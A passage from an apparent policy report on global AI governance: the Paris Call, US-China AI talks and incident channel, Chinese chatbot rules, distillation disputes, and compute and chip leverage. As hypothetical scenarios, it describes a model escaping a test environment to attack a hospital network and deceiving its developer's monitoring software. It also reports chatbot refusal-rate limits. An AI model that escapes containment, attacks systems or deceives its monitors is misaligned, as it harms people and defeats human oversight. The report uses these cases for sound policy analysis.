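Three more governments almost certainly signed, since the list "is being updated" according to the Canadian page. It is less clear why the Dutch list omits Japan's Sakana AI. The company may have withdrawn its signature, or the Dutch government may have left it out by mistake. The Dutch list also omits the four civil society groups, probably because the government chose not to include them rather than because all four withdrew. Nine is therefore a safer figure than six for the number of governments, while the number of companies could be nine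 or ten.

The texts also differ by one word, "verification", which the French and Dutch versions include among the areas that urgently need results and the Canadian version omits. The Canadian government may have copied an earlier draft. The difference has little practical effect, because none of the commitments that follow explains how to verify a developer's claims.

### Who stayed outside

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta and China did not sign either, and none of the four appears to have given a public reason. No Chinese developer is on either list, nor are Amazon, Nvidia or xAI.

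The American government's position at the Security Council suggests that it objects to new international structures, although the Paris Call creates none. Bessent had supported an American regulator for frontier AI, so his presence may mean that part of the administration is more sympathetic. Meta had refused to sign the European code partly because of legal uncertainty, and could have had similar doubts about promising "strict compliance". These are guesses. Google's absence is harder to explain because it signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code.

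Of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on the Paris lists. Germany is missing, although Chancellor Merz had signed the earlier call in September. The European Commission, which has more legal power over frontier developers than any of the governments that signed, is missing too. Germany is unlikely to have turned against international standards in seven weeks. Some leaders may not have been at the meeting, or may have needed more time to approve the text.

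### The criticism from CeSIA

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Its earlier article *Attachez vos ceintures* complains that manufacturers can't sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without outside certification, while AI developers assess themselves against levels of acceptable risk they set themselves. The European code does ask its signatories to use outside evaluators, but it is voluntary, so the complaint about the law is fair.

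The group wants something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* argues that an AI equivalent could set common red lines and check that countries respect them. CeSIA accepts that data centres differ from nuclear plants, but thinks some of the IAEA's methods would work for AI. It also cites a declaration in which 145 professors in Germany asked for binding safety rules and an international agreement.

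Macron described the meeting more favourably, saying that everyone had made commitments on his three priorities. This is too generous, given that the American participant's government did not sign. A better defence is that the Paris Call was agreed quickly and brought two of the three leading developers together with nine governments. An equivalent of the IAEA would need a treaty, which could take years, and would be of limited use if the United States and China stayed out.

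CeSIA nevertheless has the better argument about the text itself. Even without a treaty, the Paris Call could have set a date for the repository, named someone to receive incident reports, or said when developers must use their shutdown mechanisms. Many companies missed the deadline in the Seoul commitments, but outsiders could see which ones. They won't be able to do that with the Paris Call because it has no deadline.

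### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. The foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be central to the discussions and that Britain would seek a single set of global standards. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) describes the same aim after the Paris meeting.

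The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives it an advantage over the Paris group but will also make agreement harder. As recently as September, the G20's innovation ministers called on countries to avoid regulations that would hinder AI. Britain might persuade both countries to accept common methods for testing biological risks, for example, but mandatory testing would contradict the position Kratsios took in New York.

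The Dumfries House Principles, which Britain secured in early December, may help, but like the Seoul commitments, they are only a pledge. Google and Nvidia, neither of which had signed the Paris Call, signed the principles, so Britain now has the public support of all three leading frontier developers.

### Standards without Washington and Beijing

American companies can sign a declaration that their government rejects, and their signatures still have some value. Employees, customers and journalists can hold Anthropic to its promise to disclose known risks. The allied governments can also act on much of the Paris Call themselves by agreeing on tests, pooling their results, opening channels for whistleblowers and warning one another about incidents.

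They have some power over companies too. If Canada, Japan and Britain bought AI for their public services only from developers that had passed a common test, Larkfield would have a good reason to take the test, even if American law didn't require it. The European Commission can go further and keep a model off the European market.

But the US government can prevent an American company from keeping its promises. Suppose Larkfield has agreed to let Britain's testing institute examine Heron before release. If the Commerce Department then required a licence for foreign access, as it did for Anthropic's models in June, Larkfield would have to withdraw from the British test. The company would not break the Paris Call, since it promised to support outside evaluators only as "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The allies could refuse to buy Heron, but they would know less about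 its dangers than before.

China's absence creates a different weakness. Even if Larkfield filters Heron's answers about dangerous pathogens and every signatory approves the filters, a user in Norway could still download a Chinese open-weight model and remove its safeguards. As long as the best open-weight models are less capable than Heron, the filters keep users from getting the most dangerous help. The filters will protect much less once a Chinese developer releases an open-weight model as capable as Heron, and the signatories have no agreement with China that would delay such a release.

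The allies also can't verify the most important claims without the host countries' cooperation. To check how much computation a company used, or whether it paused a training run, inspectors would need access to its computers or records, most of which are in the United States or China. American companies could let inspectors in, but the US government could object. The Call for Control asks UN members to consider an institution that could "enable verification". That institution could inspect the leading developers only if the US and Chinese governments both allowed it.

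## Talks with China and China's own rules

While allied leaders were collecting signatures in New York and Paris, the American government was talking directly to China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, which the signatories of the Paris Call agreed only to explore. The United States and China have not agreed on any requirements for developers. China has its own rules for companies operating there, and some are stricter than California's or Europe's, but they mostly address different dangers.

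### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China had held no official dialogue on AI since May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the earlier talks largely as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, while the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

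President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). According to CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Guo's statement does not mention a protocol.

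In July, American and Chinese officials met in Chengdu and argued about distillation. The exchange became public only in November, when Reuters reported that it had produced no concrete commitments.

The talks were more productive in September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister at the G20 ministerial in North Carolina, where both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies (Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety*). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips, which probably made agreement easier.

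Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published statements on the outcome. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match closely. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. But the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text still calls it AI.

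Bessent outlined an agenda on 10 November that would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The two countries were still building the channel, which would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026)).

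Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the official Chinese account (杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026) does not mention a military agreement. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump lists super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The incident channel is the firmer result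 until China confirms the military understanding.

The September texts also promised a November exchange under the new dialogue. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the incident channel still needs

Public statements do not specify who will staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what happens after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

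Suppose Heron, the model built by the hypothetical American developer Larkfield, escapes a test environment and starts attacking a hospital network in Wuhan. Larkfield has to notice the attack and tell an official in Washington. That official has to decide whether the attack is serious enough for an alert, and then reach a Chinese official who can get instructions to the hospital. California's law gives Larkfield up to 15 days to report most incidents, which is far too long for such a warning.

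The Chinese official also has to believe that the attack is an accident. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. A prompt warning would make that mistake less likely, although a government could also send a false warning to disguise a deliberate attack. Larkfield's logs would help show whether the attack was an accident, but they might also reveal how Heron works.

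Finding the right officials may be hard. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where people who know how to test frontier models often lack authority and those with it can't evaluate the models. It lists at least nine offices involved in the work in the United States alone.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent forum informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides. Regular meetings matter because a phone line doesn't help if one side declines the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call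 from the US defence secretary.

### China's rules for its developers

China mainly regulates AI as a service to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The measures do not apply to research, internal use, or services offered only abroad.

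A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, sets out the tests. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies must meet its requirements to register. They must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Each of these two sets must contain at least 500 questions. Neither California's law nor the European code sets a numerical limit on excessive refusals.

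Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy violations. The 2024 document also asks companies to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for these dangers. Heron could therefore meet every numerical target and still quadruple a novice's chance of completing a simulated biological attack.

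In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a set of proposed rules for AI developers. It resembles the safety frameworks of Western companies and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. The framework sets a yellow line and a red line for each risk. Developers can release a model below the yellow line as normal, but need additional safeguards for a model between the two lines, and must stop developing or deploying a model that crosses the red line.

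The laboratory also tested a range of models against these lines. None crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. This is more candid than what many companies publish about their own models. The framework is a recommendation, and no Chinese law requires developers to adopt it.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drafted by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models and be more open about what those models can do. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitments, though Zhipu had. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the December pledge does not include a promise to stop if no safeguard is adequate.

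The table compares three requirements. The Chinese deadline for incidents comes from general cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before public release | Register with the regulator after passing mainly content tests | Send the AI Office a risk report; no approval needed | Publish a framework and a summary of the assessment; no approval needed |
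| Biological weapons and loss of control | General instruction; detailed thresholds only in a voluntary framework | Code requires tests, safeguards and outside evaluation | Developer chooses its tests and thresholds |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 4 hours for a serious cybersecurity incident, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

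China's deadline is by far the shortest, but it may not apply to Heron's deception of Larkfield's monitoring software, because the deception damaged no network. California's law does cover this kind of deception.

The larger difference is that the Chinese regulator can stop a public AI service from launching. California has no such power, and the American federal review is voluntary. If the Chinese government added a serious test of biological risk to registration, it could enforce the test without passing a new law or persuading any company to agree to it. For now, the regulator uses this power mainly to control what chatbots say.

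### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at China's annual AI conference in July 2025. Xi repeated the proposal that November at a meeting of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, arguing that the organisation could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", as Dawn reported. Trump had left before the leaders' session. In the same speech, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, Xi (2025) also spoke of the widening gap in global development, which suggests that the proposal is meant to attract developing countries.

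At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation, which will probably be based there. China's economic planning agency also released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance. It also released a collection of successful uses of AI from more than 20 countries. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. None of the outcomes they report would require a developer to test a model or delay its release.

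The offer is still well judged. Before the UN's dialogue in Geneva that month, the organisers asked governments and other groups to rank their priorities. Governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A government with few computers and no frontier developer gains more from training and cheap models than from a rule about red lines.

The United States is also recruiting partners. In June, it signed a joint statement on AI opportunity with 34 other countries at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Both powers are attracting partners mainly by promising growth and access, and neither grouping requires a country to adopt a safety standard to join.

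A smaller Chinese initiative deals more directly with safety. At a UN-run summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. The network of testing institutes, to which China does not belong, has done similar work since 2024. The two efforts could lead to common methods or to rival scores for the same model.

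### The distillation dispute

A developer can distil a rival's model without breaking into anything, by asking it questions and training its own model on the useful answers. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes the project, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones.

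At Chengdu, officials from the US Commerce Department warned that some of this distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against actual theft, according to an American official. On 27 July, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)). That claim is plausible but hard to check, because anyone can run a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers, and the developer then has no record of the questions users ask the model.

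The dispute then took on a military side when another Reuters review, of more than 80 papers and patents, found that Chinese military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). On 8 September three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

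Distillation is an ordinary technique, as the Chinese defence says, but the complaint is about its scale and the terms of use, which that defence doesn't address. The American case is weaker on how much distillation helped Chinese developers. One American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. All three people have an interest in the answer. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much each company gained from it.

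However large the problem is, it makes sharing safety information harder, because a good record of a safety test can also be used to train a model. When the American and Singaporean institutes got different scores for the same model, they found the cause by exchanging logs and reading transcripts together. If American and Chinese testers did this with Heron, on 500 difficult tasks with ten attempts at each, the Chinese team would receive 5,000 transcripts from a frontier model, about as many answers as the Shanghai researchers selected from o1. Larkfield would object, and the Commerce Department might call sharing the transcripts an export.

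The testers could exchange methods and scores without sharing transcripts, but then neither could find the other's mistakes. Developers also have a reason to hide their models' written reasoning, because rivals can use it to train their own models. That same reasoning is valuable to testers for spotting a model that is planning to deceive. A firm agreement on distillation would therefore help safety as well as commerce, and China's stated willingness to act on real theft could be a starting point.

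### Open-weight models after release

Larkfield can add a filter to Heron overnight or switch the model off, but nobody can do either to downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Its developer can attach conditions to the licence, but someone planning a crime will ignore them. Any release condition therefore has to take effect before publication, and only the developer or a government with power over the developer can ensure this.

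Chinese companies must register chatbots that they open to the public in China. This requirement does not apply when a user in Norway, for example, downloads a Chinese company's model and runs it privately, because that use involves no service in China.

American companies now use these models heavily. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), companies use the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

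These recommendations may protect the government from a hidden flaw in a Chinese model or from depending on a foreign supplier, but they do little to prevent misuse. A rule for federal contractors has no effect on a criminal who has downloaded a copy, and an open-weight model can't be recalled whether it is American or Chinese. The federal review framework of August 2026 also exempts open-weight models, so an American replacement might reach the public with less official scrutiny than Heron.

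A company such as Airbnb could refuse models that have not passed a shared test, and if enough companies did so, Moonshot or Alibaba would have a commercial reason to take it. This would influence models that Chinese developers want foreign businesses to adopt, but it would not stop those developers from publishing a model that failed.

### What the two sides have called shareable

The table sets out what officials of each government have presented as a subject for cooperation.

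| Topic | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Loss of control | Bessent put human oversight on the agenda | Xi called for keeping AI under human control |
| Misuse | Bessent spoke in May of keeping models from non-state actors | September account refers to jointly preventing misuse and abuse |
| Military operations | Bessent reported an agreement in November | Absent from the November account |
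| Testing before deployment | Bessent put it on the agenda | Absent from the November account |
| Biological weapons | Not named in the September text | Not named in the September text |

The Chinese wording on misuse comes from Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). China's interest in keeping AI under human control predates these talks. In a 2023 speech to the UN Security Council, Chinese ambassador Zhang Jun said that people must be able to stop an AI system at critical moments (cited in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026).

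The absence of biological weapons is odd, since both countries worry about them at home. The American testing centre, CAISI, has orders to examine the risk, and the 2024 document behind China's standard mentions it. Tsinghua CISS argues that neither country gains if small groups acquire abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. The subject may be too sensitive for a summit text.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises starting with a short list of narrow risks that specialists can treat as technical problems. Red lines and limits on release should wait until the two sides trust each other more, and export controls should have separate talks. This order makes sense, because the topics need very different amounts of verification:

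- An incident channel needs almost none. Regular test calls would show whether somebody answers, though a government could still hide an incident.
- Filters against biological misuse are fairly easy to check in a model that outsiders can use. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone. Chinese testers would need permission to examine Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China.
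- Control over models inside a company is much harder to check. Inspectors would need access to staff, logs and unreleased models, which is the access that both governments have most reason to refuse.
- A limit on training would require some way to count computation in each country's data centres, including any it has not declared.
- A promise about military decisions may be impossible to verify from outside, since an observer who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person approved it.

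Open publication therefore makes Chinese models the easiest to test and the hardest to recall.

### Whether to wait for China

One approach is for allies to agree first and for China to join later, once the tests work and the benefits of membership are clear. This resembles the American-led coalition that Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed at Évian. The allies already have testing institutes that work together, and the companies at the frontier are American, so rules binding those companies would cover today's most capable models. Waiting for Chinese agreement could give Beijing a veto over rules for models that it doesn't make.

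The opposing view is that a standard without China will fail. Chinese developers would gain customers by avoiding the cost of compliance, and their open-weight models would undo the standard's protections. China would also have little reason to accept a standard that its rivals wrote partly to stay ahead of it, particularly now that it has 29 signatories for an organisation of its own. Bessent gave Beijing further grounds for suspicion when he said, in the interview where he announced the military understanding, that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

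Which view is right depends on the danger. An allied rule requiring developers to isolate the models they test could have prevented the Hugging Face hack, whatever China did. Better security against theft would also help regardless of what China does, so the allies have no good reason to wait for China before they act on accidents and security.

Misuse is different, because open-weight models will eventually undo the protection from Heron's filters. If Chinese open-weight models are nine months behind Heron, a rule among allies gives governments nine months to improve vaccines or the screening of DNA orders. After that, the protection depends on what Chinese developers choose to publish. A joint slowdown in training would need China's participation even sooner, because American companies would be unlikely to hold back for long while a Chinese rival caught up.

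The allies can write a full standard in one negotiation while the United States and China work on warnings and a few tests for biological misuse in another. The main danger is that the allied standard becomes so closely tied to the contest with China that Beijing will never sign it. The allies could reduce that danger by publishing their test methods, as the network of institutes already does, and by keeping the conditions for passing a test separate from the rules on who may buy American models. A Chinese developer could then meet the standard without its government having to join an American coalition.

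## Electricity and chips as bargaining power

Training a frontier model takes chips and the electricity to run them. China produces more electricity than the United States and the European Union combined, and guests at the Évian lunch worried about its energy supplies. But chips are scarcer in 2026, so they give their owner more bargaining power. The best AI chips come from American designers and their suppliers in Taiwan and allied countries, and China can't make enough of its own. The United States has used chips to win promises about security and supply, but hardly ever about testing models.

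### Electricity supply and demand

In the table, a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced in 2025 | About 4,400 TWh | About 10,400 TWh | About 2,800 TWh |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | About 53 GW | About 540 GW | About 80 GW |
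| Growth in demand | Close to 2% in 2026 | 5.5% in 2026 | About 2% a year to 2030 |
| Share of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024 | 45% | 25% | 15% (all of Europe) |
| Data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | About 14 GW (with the Middle East and Africa) |

The first two rows are rounded figures from the US Energy Information Administration, China's National Energy Administration and, for Europe, industry statistics. The growth rates are International Energy Agency forecasts from *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* and *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. The data-centre shares come from the agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and is the source for the last row. That row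 is the least certain because published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which produce far less than their maximum on average, so growth in annual demand is a better guide to what its grid can absorb. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses about 8.8 TWh. China's expected demand growth in 2026 equals the use of about 65 such sites, compared with about 10 for America and 6 for Europe. Much of China's extra electricity goes to factories and electric cars, but a country that can add that much in a year can probably find a few gigawatts for AI.

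This will be harder for the American grid. Data centres used about 4 percent of American electricity in 2024, compared with about 1 percent in China, and the IEA expects them to cause around half of the growth in American demand to 2030. European electricity demand won't return to its 2021 level before 2028, which suggests that Europe's small share of computing has causes other than a shortage of power stations.

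### What one gigawatt can train

Two formulas show how much electricity and how many chips a frontier model needs:

- chips = site power ÷ power per chip, including cooling
- training time = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that a training run achieves. The table applies the formulas to a one-gigawatt site and a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train, which is California's threshold.

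| | Nvidia B200 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, per chip | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.76 × 10¹⁵ |
| Power per chip before cooling | 1.8 kW | 1.5 kW |
| Power per chip with cooling | 2.16 kW | 1.8 kW |
| Chips the site can run | 463,000 | 556,000 |
| Operations per second, whole site, at 40% utilisation | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Training time | 2.5 days | 6.9 days |

The speeds come from Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. They rate the B200 at about 2.5 times the speed of the H100, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, and the 910C at about 0.76 times. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training.

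Nvidia lists 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight B200s, or 1.8 per chip. The Huawei figure is an average for a real site in Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the computing equipment there receives 170 megawatts, and Cottier and Bye count about 113,000 chips, which makes 1.5 kilowatts each. The calculation adds a fifth for cooling, which assumes an efficient site. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, so 40 percent is realistic for Nvidia chips. It may be too high for Huawei's, whose software is less mature. At 20 percent utilisation, the Huawei site would need two weeks.

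Even two weeks is a short time to train a frontier model. The difficulty is finding 556,000 chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye, so one full site would need about three-fifths of them. Electricity isn't an obstacle, because the seven-day run would use about 164 gigawatt-hours, which China consumes roughly every eight minutes.

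### Horinger and Colossus 2

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has one of China's largest AI data centres. In November, Cottier and Bye estimated that it had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips at Horinger, so researchers estimated it, starting with how much power the campus could use. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building. From the units' type and size, they estimated how much heat each building could remove, and therefore how much power its equipment could use. They left out one of the three zones because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The other two had four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of equipment.

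They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed water vapour over a cooling tower, and another showed the coloured traces that fans leave when they turn between exposures. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. To estimate which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye compared the buildings' opening dates with Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

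The result depends heavily on the sales estimates, since satellite images don't show the chips. The 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* had put the American site at 1,475,000 H100s, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5 percent. Even the top of Horinger's range would be less than a tenth of the American site's total. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

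At 40 percent utilisation, Horinger could complete the 10²⁶-operation run in about five weeks, and Colossus 2 could complete it in two days if it did nothing else. Chinese developers can therefore train a model large enough to fall under California's rules. The shortage limits how many models they can train, how many experiments they can run first and how many customers they can serve afterwards. A standard that relied on keeping China below a compute threshold would fail, but China would still find it harder than the United States to release a series of such models quickly.

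### Whether abundant power gives China the advantage

The argument that electricity gives China an advantage is partly right. A 910C needs about 2.7 times as much electricity as a B200 for the same work, which a country with plenty of electricity can tolerate. China can also build the data centres. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, completed a one-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips.

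But by July Z.ai had switched on only part of the site and was running multiple clusters of 10,000 chips. If those chips use as much power as the 910C, each cluster needs about 18 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt site could power more than fifty. Z.ai may be filling the site in stages, as most builders do. Even so, its progress is consistent with China being able to supply a gigawatt of power faster than the chips to use it.

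Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.9 million 910C chips, more than twice as many as Huawei had sold by the end of March. They would need about 3.5 gigawatts, including cooling, which is a lot for one site but little for China's grid, which added 540 gigawatts of capacity in a year. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). If Chinese buyers had lacked the electricity to run the chips, Huawei would have had a reason to export them.

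*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will also produce far less total computing power, roughly one twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's chips should go from nearly 3 times to 9 times as much computation per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

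Electricity could become decisive if China solved its chip problem while American developers were still waiting for grid connections. Washington could also solve that problem by selling China chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide about 37 times Horinger's computing power. For now, chips give the United States more to offer in a negotiation than electricity gives China.

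### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, a coalition built around this advantage. It aims to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and chips to energy. Its members say they want to reduce excessive dependencies and support trusted AI developers and vendors.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) lists 24 members by late June 2026. The list has since grown to 26 countries, including Britain, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, plus the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) dates the EU's signature to 25 June, when the American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models was still in force. Canada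 and Taiwan are only observers, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Among Pax Silica's members, the Netherlands has the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, South Korea makes memory, and the Gulf states have money and energy. At least three members have promised funding. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the group as more transactional than the Biden administration's arrangements and less concerned with restricting access to frontier AI. American chip designers depend on Dutch machines and Korean memory, which gives the Netherlands and South Korea bargaining power of their own. A Dutch threat to withhold machines from America's suppliers would be far more serious than a threat to stop buying Claude, though it would also hurt the Netherlands.

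On 15 November, ten members, including the United States, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The State Department had announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for the initiative, but the public record doesn't show how much it has spent. The declaration doesn't specify how members will carry out their commitments. The group on technology security and resilience could discuss how to protect a model's parameters from theft, but none of the five is about testing models for dangerous abilities.

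### Security terms in the Gulf

The Gulf deals show more clearly what the United States asks for in exchange for chips. In May 2025, it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to a White House fact sheet, the UAE's two main promises were to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and to align its national security rules more closely with American ones, including by preventing the diversion of American technology.

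That November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to Humain, a Saudi company, and G42, an Emirati company that had signed the Seoul commitments. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. At about two kilowatts per chip, G42's chips would use less than 2 percent of the power of a five-gigawatt campus. Approving chips in small batches lets Washington check how a buyer behaves before approving more. Buyers will also need replacements as chips age, so the United States keeps some influence after the first delivery.

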